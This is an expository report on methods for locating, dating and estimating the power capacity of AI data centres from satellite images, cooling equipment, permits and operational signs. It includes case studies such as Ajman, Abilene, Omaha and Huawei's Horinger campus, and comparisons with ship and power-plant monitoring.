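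Analysts can use electricity records to rule out some of the remaining buildings. A warehouse may resemble a data hall from above but uses little power. An aluminium smelter draws a large, steady load like a data centre's, but analysts can usually recognise the smelter in an image. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out, because they also contain chips that run day and night and need constant cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest about 500 MW. Analysts would need the utility's cooperation to get electricity records, and the records would not cover a site that generates its own power.

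### The disagreement over searching from scratch

The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to discovering data centres. It doubts that an analyst could reliably recognise even a hyperscale site (one of at least 50 to 100 MW) without already knowing its location, because the buildings may be too generic and designs vary between companies and countries. It describes automated detection as mostly a concept, since a model would need a great many training images and a way to tell data centres from other industrial buildings.

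Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic and consider sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents mostly detectable, primarily by satellite, as long as nobody deliberately hides them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also depends on finding large secret projects, but relies on more than images to do so. In a post defending it, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that such projects would be hard to hide from a combination of supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers.

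Part of the disagreement is about who is searching. A government can check 10,000 false alarms, but a researcher who buys a few images at a time can't. Neither side has strong evidence on whether the buildings are recognisable at all. The optimists rely on Clymer's classifier but do not give its false-alarm rate. The Federation of American Scientists studied two sites whose locations it already knew, so its doubts come from an analyst's experience, not a failed search. A better test would be to search a region for which someone else has a reliable list of sites and count the finds, misses and false alarms.

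So far, public researchers have found most sites through written sources. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other databases, then uses images to confirm the location and study the site. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta project in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites. In both cases, text had already narrowed the search to a small area. When images are not enough, the researchers return to documents such as building permits, which often contain a more precise address.

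*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also starts with vendors' records, then uses images to confirm each address. This check can fail if the address belongs to another building on the campus or if the latest image is older than the data centre.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. It derived the world total from its estimates of chip sales, so the interval reflects uncertainty about both how many chips exist and what the listed sites contain.

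This figure is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly lists data centres in the United States and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Much of the missing capacity may therefore be at sites it has not tried to find. Some sites are also too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

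Owners are easier to trace than locations. Koopmanschap and Barten, using earlier Epoch AI figures, report that researchers could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located only 15 per cent in specific buildings. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

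### A successful search at sea

The closest precedent for finding undeclared data centres from orbit comes from shipping. Many large vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio, but others have no transmitter or switch it off. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used radar images from 2017 to 2021 to map both groups. An algorithm picked out spots much brighter than the sea around them, and a neural network discarded false detections and estimated each vessel's length. They then looked for a broadcast from the same place and time as each vessel. About three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking systems.

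The researchers also used the broadcasts to measure their detection rate, since their system should have found any ship that was broadcasting from inside the area of an image. It found more than 95 per cent of ships longer than 50 metres and about 80 per cent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell steeply for smaller ships. A verifier could do the same with declared data centres, by running a classifier that had not been trained on them and counting how many it found. The verifier would then investigate the sites that the classifier flagged but nobody had declared.

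Ships are much easier to detect than data centres, though. A metal hull gives a bright radar echo against dark water, while a data centre stands among thousands of other buildings. The researchers also had billions of broadcast ship positions as ground truth. A detection rate measured on declared data centres would overstate the rate for undeclared ones if their owners had disguised them.

### Reading dates from a series of images

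Once an analyst knows where a site is, images become much more useful. A new data centre changes a large area of land over many months, and the changes come in a fairly regular order. The Federation of American Scientists lists the main stages, most of which leave visible traces:

| Stage | What appears from above | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare ground, vehicles, fenced yards | Free, 10 m |
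| Layout | Outline of the site and its first roads | Free, 10 m |
| Foundations | Dark base layer, then pale concrete | Commercial |
| Steel framing | Thin metal frames on the concrete | Commercial |
| Roofing and cladding | A closed roof, often pale | Free, 10 m |
| Cooling and substations | Rows of units, transformers | Commercial, about 30 cm to count fans |
| Commissioning | Little change to the building | Other evidence |

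A satellite image shows only whether a construction stage had begun by the day it was taken, so the start date lies between the last image without the change and the first image with it. If a roof has no chillers on 1 March and has them on 30 April, workers installed them during those 60 days. Using the midpoint, 31 March, as the estimate could be wrong by up to 30 days.

The precision therefore depends on how often someone photographs the site. Epoch AI reports that coarse images arrive about every three days, so in clear weather an analyst can date land clearing to within a few days. Sharp images arrive irregularly, which makes the installation of cooling equipment much harder to date. Cloud can lengthen the wait for a usable image of either kind. The delay matters most when a site is growing fast. By the time a new image shows that a campus has passed 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, its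 capacity may already be 1.2 or 1.5 GW.

Large campuses also open in stages, so analysts date each building separately. For example, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* lists one building at the Virginia site as operational and construction of another, on cleared land, as having just begun.

Satellite images taken before the roof goes on can also show the foundations of the data hall. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an analyst might be able to estimate from these foundations how many rows of racks the builder has planned. A verifier who begins watching after the roof is complete would need satellite images taken earlier.

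### The Ajman data centre

The Federation of American Scientists used a series of images to check the developer Khazna's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna had announced a site of 100,000 square metres with 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total.

On 15 October 2024, Khazna said the project had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the start of a road. An image from May 2024 already shows two fenced construction yards.

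A press release on 21 April 2025 reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on 3 April, shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground at the eastern end. Builders could have made progress in those 18 days, but images from 28 May and 10 June still show them covering the dark base layer with paler material, probably concrete. The metal frames were only nearing completion around 22 August. The announcement was therefore about four months early, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", which the Federation of American Scientists considers possible.

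Khazna also pushed back the opening date. In October 2024, it expected the site to operate by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026. The first schedule was ambitious, since most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and the images show that the builders were not keeping to it. By 13 November 2025, after the original opening date, they had made significant progress on the roof.

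This case is easier than most for a verifier. Khazna had published the location and had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, so the images only needed to show that something was missing. A party that wanted to exceed a limit would have a reason to understate its progress, and might not disclose a building at all.

### Measuring delays in 2026

In 2026, journalists and analysts began using the same method on many sites at once. The Financial Times worked with SynMax, a company that estimates construction progress from satellite images and checks its estimates against permits, public statements and interviews. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* summarises the finding that about 40 per cent of the US projects due for completion in 2026 risked missing their deadlines, some by more than three months.

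One of them was a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle was developing for OpenAI. The plan called for ten buildings and 1.4 GW, with delivery in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots and signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At another OpenAI-linked project, a 1.2 GW site in Milam County, Texas, only one building was under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and the Milam County developer, SB Energy, all said they were on schedule.

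Satellite images can help establish when a data centre is finished, but not when it was due. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays Are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* therefore compares construction progress with deadlines such as those that companies give investors. A company and an analyst can agree on what the images show and still disagree about whether a project is late, for example if the company promised only the first building by that date and the analyst expected the whole campus. Projects can also miss their deadlines even as construction gets faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which covers 138 projects under weekly satellite monitoring, finds that build times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground.

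The choice of projects matters just as much. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that Sightline Climate, another data company, estimated that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could face delays. As much as 11 GW of that capacity had been announced but showed no signs of construction. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rejected Sightline's US figures, which put about 5 GW under construction out of roughly 12 GW due that year. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has trained its own model on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, and they say the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW.

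SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline counted too many speculative announcements and too few ordinary projects. One example is Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus that was supposed to open its first 300 MW in 2026. Images show no physical progress there, but SemiAnalysis had never expected it to open that year. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves changed by only about 1 per cent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells a competing tracker and so has an interest in discrediting rivals, but its objection applies to any estimate of the share of projects running late, because that share depends heavily on which announcements the analyst took seriously.

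Its case studies also show why a finished roof is a poor guide to when a data centre will open. In March 2025, the developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius promised 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The outer shell went up quickly. In September, an executive said the first 50 MW building was about to be delivered, but images showed only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof. On 15 December, workers were still installing the second batch. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the site was running at about a quarter of the capacity promised for the end of the year. At Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, an image from 29 October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers, making it clear that the company would miss its target of 250 MW by the end of December.

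Some causes of delay are not visible at the site until much later. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 2029, because it learned from regulatory filings that the site depends on a new gas pipeline that had not secured a route across state land.

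## Estimating power capacity from cooling equipment

Once a site's cooling equipment is installed, an analyst can use it to estimate how much power the site can support. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat that must be removed, and chips slow down when they overheat, so an owner who has spent billions of dollars on chips has a strong reason to buy enough cooling.

The heat is also very concentrated. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over 2 metres tall and uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans and air conditioners can't remove heat that concentrated, so a liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the hall. The equipment that finally releases the heat needs a lot of fresh air, so it is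 normally outdoors.

### From fans to megawatts

The analyst starts by identifying the type of equipment. In a cooling tower, a large fan pulls air up through a spray of warm water, and some of the water evaporates, cooling the rest. An air-cooled chiller is a big refrigerator with small fans that draw outside air over its hot coils. A dry cooler also blows air over coils and evaporates no water, but its fans can be as large as a cooling tower's. Evaporating one kilogram of water absorbs about as much heat as warming 240 kilograms of air by 10 °C, so a tower can shed far more heat per fan than a dry cooler.

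For equipment that only warms air, the heat it removes depends on how much air the fans move:

heat removed per second = mass of air moved per second × specific heat of air × rise in air temperature

The specific heat of air is about 1 kilojoule per kilogram per degree Celsius. If a fan moves 5 kilograms of air per second and the air warms by 10 °C, the airflow removes 50 kW of heat. Two such fans remove 100 kW, which is why power capacity can be estimated by counting fans.

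Manufacturers' specifications give the actual capacity of each product. Barth, Menberg and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, used data on 527 air-cooled units and 634 cooling towers with fans on top to fit two simple relations:

capacity of an air-cooled chiller = 53.3 kW × number of fans

capacity of a cooling tower = 130.5 kW × footprint in square metres

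The model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* works in much the same way. Its analysts used specifications for hundreds of products to relate cooling capacity to the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit, with separate regressions for chillers and towers. They then apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

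The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. According to a rule of thumb in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, cooling uses 60 to 80 per cent of the electricity that does not go to computers. At a PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 MW of IT power uses another 40 MW, of which 8 to 16 MW goes to things other than cooling. The cooling equipment must then remove 108 to 116 MW of heat, so the overhead is about 1.1.

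Peak PUE is the maximum power the whole facility can use divided by the maximum its computers can use. It tends to be slightly higher than annual PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. Choosing the wrong value changes the estimate of facility power by about 17 per cent but does not affect the estimate of IT power, because the method calculates IT power first.

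Suppose an analyst counts 100 air-cooled chillers beside a hall, each with 24 fans. The relation from Barth and colleagues gives 24 × 53.3 kW, or 1.28 MW, per chiller and 128 MW in total. Dividing by an overhead of 1.1 gives 116 MW of IT power, and multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 163 MW for the facility.

### The cooling towers at Omaha

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. For these 14 fans, Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document states the capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

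144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 per cent, but the permit figure is calculated from water flow on the assumption that the towers cool the water by 10 °F (about 5.6 °C). If they cooled it by 7 °C, the same flow would carry about 267 MW. The conversion also includes heat that a chiller's compressor adds to the water. Barth and colleagues use 3.51 kW per ton, the usual figure for heat removed from the building itself, which would lower the permit figure to 169 MW.

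The match also tests only the step from fans to cooling capacity, and getting that capacity almost exactly right was evidently not enough to determine IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW of IT power, but dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1.1 would give about 190 MW. Even 169 MW of cooling would support about 150 MW of computing. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for extreme heat. Epoch AI also uses regulatory filings and data on chips for this site.

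### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's estimates nearly matched the documented cooling capacity in the two cases where it had one. In other cases it compared the model's results with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. Epoch AI estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value should be between about 71 and 140 MW four times out of five.

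The range of 77 to 118 per cent probably understates the model's error. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. The range is therefore more like a poverty model's accuracy on the villages used to fit it than its accuracy on held-out villages. According to product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs it. For example, running a fan faster removes more heat, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts cannot determine fan speed from the images.

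The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's first Colossus site, which has both towers and chillers, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible figure would. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT power alone, which is more than the 300 MW planned from the grid, though the site also has gas turbines.

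The company's second Memphis site allows a closer comparison. In an image from September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW. A stock-market filing by SpaceX, whose AI division owns the site, gives "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power" for the first group of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as the power of the servers alone and puts total IT power at 239 MW. The chiller estimate was 84 per cent of that. By June 2026, the estimate from cooling equipment had risen to about 850 MW, or 90 per cent of the 946 MW that Epoch AI derived from the filing. Epoch AI used this second estimate to check a figure it already had, so the comparison wasn't blind.

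Permanent cooling equipment doesn't always set an upper limit on a site's power capacity, either. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have about 1,390 MW of cooling capacity in early 2027 but 1,531 MW of IT power, and suggests that mobile coolers could make up the difference.

Barth and colleagues ran a more independent test. They fitted their relations to manufacturers' data and then compared the results with the known capacities of equipment on real buildings:

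| | Chillers at a research campus in Karlsruhe, Germany | Cooling towers in Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 36 | 596 |
| Actual total capacity | 14.9 MW | 2.3 GW |
| Error in the total | 7.7% too high | 23% too high |
| Sum of individual errors, ignoring sign, as a share of the total | 18.5% | 48% |

The chiller estimates were quite good, especially for units above 400 kW, where none was off by more than 25 per cent. The tower estimates were much worse, and the model generally overestimated the capacity of towers above 16 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the towers at Omaha have a capacity of about 30 MW each, although its model uses fan diameter rather than the footprint that Barth and colleagues used.

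Counting was a minor source of error. Barth and colleagues trained a neural network to find cooling equipment in aerial photographs (*Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks*, 2023), and its total count of chiller fans was off by less than 1 per cent. It was less reliable at finding every unit, and detected 88 per cent of the visible cooling capacity in an industrial area of Freiburg, Germany. An analyst studying one known site can look for missed units by eye, but can't see how much heat each unit removes.

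That uncertainty matters more at a data centre than in a city. After correcting their model, Barth and colleagues estimated a typical uncertainty of 51 per cent for a single building in Manhattan, 33 per cent for a block and only about 2 per cent for the whole borough, because errors in thousands of different units largely cancelled out. A data centre may have a hundred identical chillers. If the regression overestimates the capacity of one by 20 per cent, it overestimates them all by the same amount, so counting more of them doesn't reduce the percentage error.

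### Misread and missing fans

Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water.

The confusion is understandable, since the site's fans are only slightly larger than the tower fans at Omaha. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* reports that the site has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power. If all 172 fans serve that building, each removes roughly 2 MW of heat, compared with 15 MW for a tower fan at Omaha.

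Epoch AI's estimates for the site have changed considerably. Its *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings, or around a gigawatt each, and warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. The current estimate relies on company statements, regulatory filings and chip data as well as images, but Epoch AI does not list its cooling model among the evidence. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the current estimate implies about 443 MW of facility power for the first building. This is consistent with the view of Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, that Fairwater is a 450 MW data centre Microsoft was known to be building in the same town.

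Checking against floor area helped expose the original mistake because the result was several times too high. A smaller error, such as confusing two models of chiller, could easily pass the same check. Dry cooling may become more common where local water systems can't meet peak demand, so analysts will often have to distinguish the large fans it uses from cooling towers. Colossus 2 already has several arrays of these fans.

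Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious fans to count. This is a serious gap, since Amazon builds some of the largest AI sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW.

Other designs can defeat the method. Barth and colleagues could not detect equipment under a roof, or units with a type of fan that is hard to recognise from above. A system that releases its heat into a lake may have no outdoor fans. US law restricts discharging hot water into rivers, but a verifier can't assume that every country does.

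### Power equipment and permits at Abilene

Analysts can check a cooling estimate against the equipment that supplies electricity. US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists the number and capacity of the generators. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, but sometimes they install much less, which Epoch AI finds is increasingly common at the largest AI data centres. The generators' total capacity can therefore greatly underestimate the site's power capacity.

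A substation's capacity limits how much power a site can take from the grid, but part of that capacity may be for neighbours or later buildings. Permits are also useful because they cover equipment that hasn't been installed yet. The owner may change those plans, though, whereas an image shows the equipment actually on site.

Epoch AI combined these kinds of evidence at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which has eight data centre buildings. Images show rectangular cooling units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI's analysts identified as air-cooled chillers. The developer, Crusoe, describes the same system in a passage quoted in SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*, so a mistake like the one at Fairwater is unlikely.

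Six sources, including direct reports and the cooling and chip models, gave estimates between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, as the most trustworthy and consistent value, rather than averaging the six.

The power equipment supports that choice only if the analyst knows what each part is for. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, which together could supply 150 MW to each of the eight buildings, close to 147 MW. The site also has gas turbines, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Crusoe finished 360 MW of generating capacity there in January 2026. An analyst who added the turbines to the substations would get 195 MW per building, higher than any of the six estimates.

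In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six buildings totaling 618 MW, or 103 MW each. This matches the IT power per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. If each building can use 147 MW in total, the peak PUE is about 1.43, close to Epoch AI's default of 1.4. Oracle's statement is strong evidence for the IT power, but it doesn't separately confirm the 147 MW.

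Even an official figure can mislead if it's unclear what it includes. In April 2026, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was already operational at Abilene. That would be enough for one building and part of another if it meant facility power, but it fits two buildings almost exactly if it meant IT power. Epoch AI's *Changelog* adopted the second reading, estimated that 200 MW of IT power corresponded to about 300 MW of facility power, and delayed the timeline for the rest of the campus.

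### Why few surveyed sites are needed

Like a poverty map, the cooling model uses regression to estimate a hidden quantity from visible features, but it needs far less ground-truth data because it uses a physical proxy. The chiller relation in Barth and colleagues has only one parameter to estimate, which can be done without visiting a data centre.

Epoch AI also uses its model on Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, China. It found that only two of the three zones had enough cooling for AI work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's IT power at 170 MW. Local cooling equipment may remove more or less heat per fan than the products used to fit the model, and Chinese substations are often indoors, which makes them harder to use as a cross-check.

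Estimates based on manufacturers' data still need ground truth, as the 23 per cent overestimate in Manhattan shows. Barth and colleagues could correct that error using New York State's register of cooling towers, so ordinary city buildings can provide ground truth for the step from fans to heat. The main difficulty is that few of the towers they used were large, with only 15 having an estimated capacity above 30 MW. The number of spare units, the cooling overhead and the peak PUE depend on how owners design AI data centres, so a verifier can calibrate these only on confirmed AI sites.

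## Telling how much power a site is drawing

An estimate based on cooling equipment gives a site's power capacity, which may be far more than the power it draws. A site with a capacity of 100 MW may draw only 10 MW in its first months, while its owner is still installing chips.

The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images better for tracking a site's construction than its operation, because little changes visibly once the site has opened. Analysts therefore look for small signs of activity, such as vapour, moving fans and heat.

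### Learning from metered power plants

Researchers who track carbon emissions have a similar problem with power plants. They usually know a plant's capacity, but many countries don't publish how much electricity each plant generates. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions worldwide, trains models on plants with detailed records and applies those models to plants that lack such records.

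Couture, O'Connor and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tracking the Emissions of Every Power Plant on the Planet*, tried to tell from a single satellite image whether a plant was on or off. Cooling is a better sign than chimney smoke, because efficient plants with pollution controls produce little visible smoke. A steam-driven plant has to cool its steam continuously, and a working cooling tower often sends up a large white plume. Other plants discharge warm water into a river or the sea, where thermal images can detect it.

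The team collected free Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 images of 163 large coal plants in the United States, Europe and Australia. Electricity records from the time of each image showed whether the plant was on. Some models used summary statistics for the pixels in small squares around the cooling towers, chimneys and water outlets, while others were neural networks that took the squares themselves as input. All the models also used the temperature and dew point, because weather affects whether vapour is visible. The researchers never used images of the same plant for both fitting and testing.

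In *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024), Couture and a larger team also estimated how hard each plant was working. They labelled each image with the plant's capacity factor, which is its output divided by its capacity. A second model combined the results from many images into an average for the previous 30 days. Emissions then follow from simple multiplication:

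electricity generated = capacity × capacity factor × hours

emissions = electricity generated × emissions per unit of electricity

A 1,000 MW plant with an average capacity factor of 0.6 generates 432,000 MWh over 720 hours. The team applied this method to 1,042 plants in 41 countries.

The models were fairly good at telling on from off. On the measure in this table, a perfect model scores 1 and a model that always answers "on" scores 0.5:

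| Test | Best on/off scores |
|---|---|
| 2020, plants with cooling towers | 0.81 |
| 2020, plants cooled by river or sea water | 0.63 |
| 2024, plants with natural-draft towers | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| 2024, additional plants that did not meet the training criteria | 0.74 to 0.78 |

Estimating output was harder. Estimates of 30-day capacity factors had a typical error of 15 to 20 percentage points, compared with 27 for a model that gave every plant the average. The estimates also tended toward the middle of the range, so they were too low for plants running close to full capacity. In Australia, where plants run at higher capacity than most of those in the training data, the estimates were about 12 points too low. A model trained on half-empty data centres would probably also underestimate the power draw of a full one.

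Data centres use mechanical-draft cooling towers, which have fans. Couture and colleagues found in 2020 that plumes from these towers disperse quickly and are easy to miss. Natural-draft towers, the huge concrete structures with a narrow waist, produce large plumes. The 2024 tower models covered only natural-draft towers, so part of the improvement may have come from leaving out the harder cases.

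*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) checked the method against a separate US database built from measured emissions and fuel records. At the 65 plants where Climate TRACE had used images, its estimates were 1.1 per cent too low on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 46 per cent, and only 28 estimates were within 20 per cent of the database's figure. These results may overstate the method's accuracy, since the models had been trained on dozens of American plants, probably including many of the 65.

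Most plants have no plume that the models can use. For 1,726 other American plants, Climate TRACE had multiplied capacity by a national average capacity factor for the fuel. Those estimates were 50 per cent too low on average, and fewer than one in ten came within 20 per cent. Assuming that every data centre runs at, say, 80 per cent of capacity could lead to similar errors. More recently, *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error for the whole power sector of 1.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year per plant, for plants that emit between 0 and 35 million tonnes.

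### Vapour, turning fans and parked cars

Vapour over a data centre's cooling towers is good evidence that the towers are running, but its absence may only reflect the weather, because warm or dry air can hold the moisture without forming a visible cloud. When working with chimney plumes, Couture's larger team discarded all images taken at 32 °C or above, at 24 °C or above with relative humidity of 36 per cent or less, or at 14 °C or above with relative humidity of 26 per cent or less. Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers evaporate no water, so this sign is no help at sites such as Abilene or Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin.

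Fans can show activity in any weather clear enough for a photograph, because of the way many satellite cameras record colour. These cameras have separate rows of detectors for red, green and blue light, set slightly apart, so each row passes over the same spot at a slightly different moment as the satellite moves. Software lines up the three recordings to make a colour picture in which still objects look normal, but anything that moved appears in a different place in each colour.

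*Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) shows a moving aeroplane at San Diego's airport that appears as three copies, coloured red, green and blue. The distance between the copies depends on the plane's speed and the delay between recordings. On Sentinel-2, that delay can reach 2.6 seconds, according to a reply in *Rainbow planes appear in the satellite image taken by SentinelHub* (2024), a discussion on a satellite company's forum. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second would travel 650 metres in that time.

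A cooling fan stays in one place, but its blades move. Suppose a fan makes two turns per second and the camera records red and blue 0.1 seconds apart. The blades turn 72 degrees between the two recordings. If the fan has four evenly spaced blades, they end up in new positions, and coloured streaks appear where red and blue don't match. If it has five, each blade moves exactly to where the next one was, and the fan looks still. An analyst should therefore check many fans and more than one image before concluding that a building is off.

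The method works best on large cooling-tower fans. Commercial satellites usually record colour at about a quarter of their advertised resolution, so a 30-centimetre image has colour pixels roughly 1.2 metres wide. A tower fan 5 metres across covers several pixels, but a small chiller fan may not fill one.

Coloured streaks also don't show how much heat a fan is removing. Engineers run fans during tests before the chips are fully working, and many fans can change speed. In cold weather, a tower may need fewer fans for the same load.

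Parked cars are even weaker evidence. The Federation of American Scientists points out that vehicles only show that staff are probably on site. Some may belong to construction workers, since building often continues after a site opens.

### Dating the buildings at Horinger

Epoch AI combined all three signs at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. It has published its reasoning for each building in the West and South zones, the two with enough cooling for AI:

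| Date | Evidence and conclusion | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins in all three zones after an official ceremony | 0 |
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 (West) is structurally complete. Building 4 (South) lacks only several cooling towers. Workers are putting up the shells of Buildings 2 (West) and 5 (South) | 0 |
| 8 June 2025 | Paving and landscaping around Building 4 are mostly complete. Building 5 has yet to receive cooling and backup generators | 0 |
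| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 is operating: some tower fans show coloured streaks | 42 MW |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour is visible over some of Building 1's towers. Building 4 has its remaining towers, but no vapour, and a crane still stands over it | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 is operating: fans show coloured streaks and cars are parked in front. Building 5 is almost complete | 87 MW |
| 7 June 2026 | Building 2 is structurally complete, with construction equipment still around it | 87 MW |
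| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 is operating: fans show coloured streaks. Building 6 (South) is under construction, and work on Building 3 (West) has not begun | 170 MW |
| 22 December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 starts operating | 216 MW |
| 17 February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 starts operating | 351 MW |

On 5 March 2026, Building 4 had no visible vapour but Building 1, on the same campus, did, so dry air is an unlikely explanation for its absence at Building 4. Epoch AI concluded only that Building 4 was not yet operating at full capacity. It could have been running at part load.

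The starting dates are the dates of the images that showed activity, so Building 1 may have started up to 107 days earlier and Building 4 up to 68 days earlier.

The forecasts rest on other evidence. A local government announced that Building 2 had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished, and allowed three more months for installing servers. For Building 6, it averaged the roughly two years that earlier buildings at Horinger took from the start of the shell to near-full operation and its own estimate of 550 days for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus.

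The power column shows capacity rather than actual draw. When Epoch AI saw fans turning on some of Building 1's towers, it added the building's full 42 MW. The fans are good evidence that the building had started up, but they don't show whether it was drawing 42 MW or 15 MW. The estimate of about 81,000 H100-equivalents now at the site has the same limitation. Epoch AI does not list metered power among its evidence, so these dates and figures have not been tested the way the power plant models were.

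### Why heat shows on or off better than megawatts

Nearly all of a data centre's power ends up as heat, so a thermal camera might seem able to measure power directly. It can't, because the camera records only what surfaces radiate, and very little of the heat leaves that way. The extra heat radiated by a warm surface is:

extra radiation = emissivity × σ × area × (T₁⁴ − T₀⁴)

Emissivity is how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. T₁ is the temperature of the surface and T₀ that of its surroundings, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). Take a deck of chillers covering 1,000 square metres at 37 °C, with surroundings at 27 °C and an emissivity of 0.95:

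0.95 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,000 × (310⁴ − 300⁴) ≈ 61,000 watts

If the chillers serve a 50 MW load, this 61 kW is about 0.1 per cent of the heat. Almost all the rest leaves in warm air, or as vapour if the site has cooling towers. Dry air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these cameras use.
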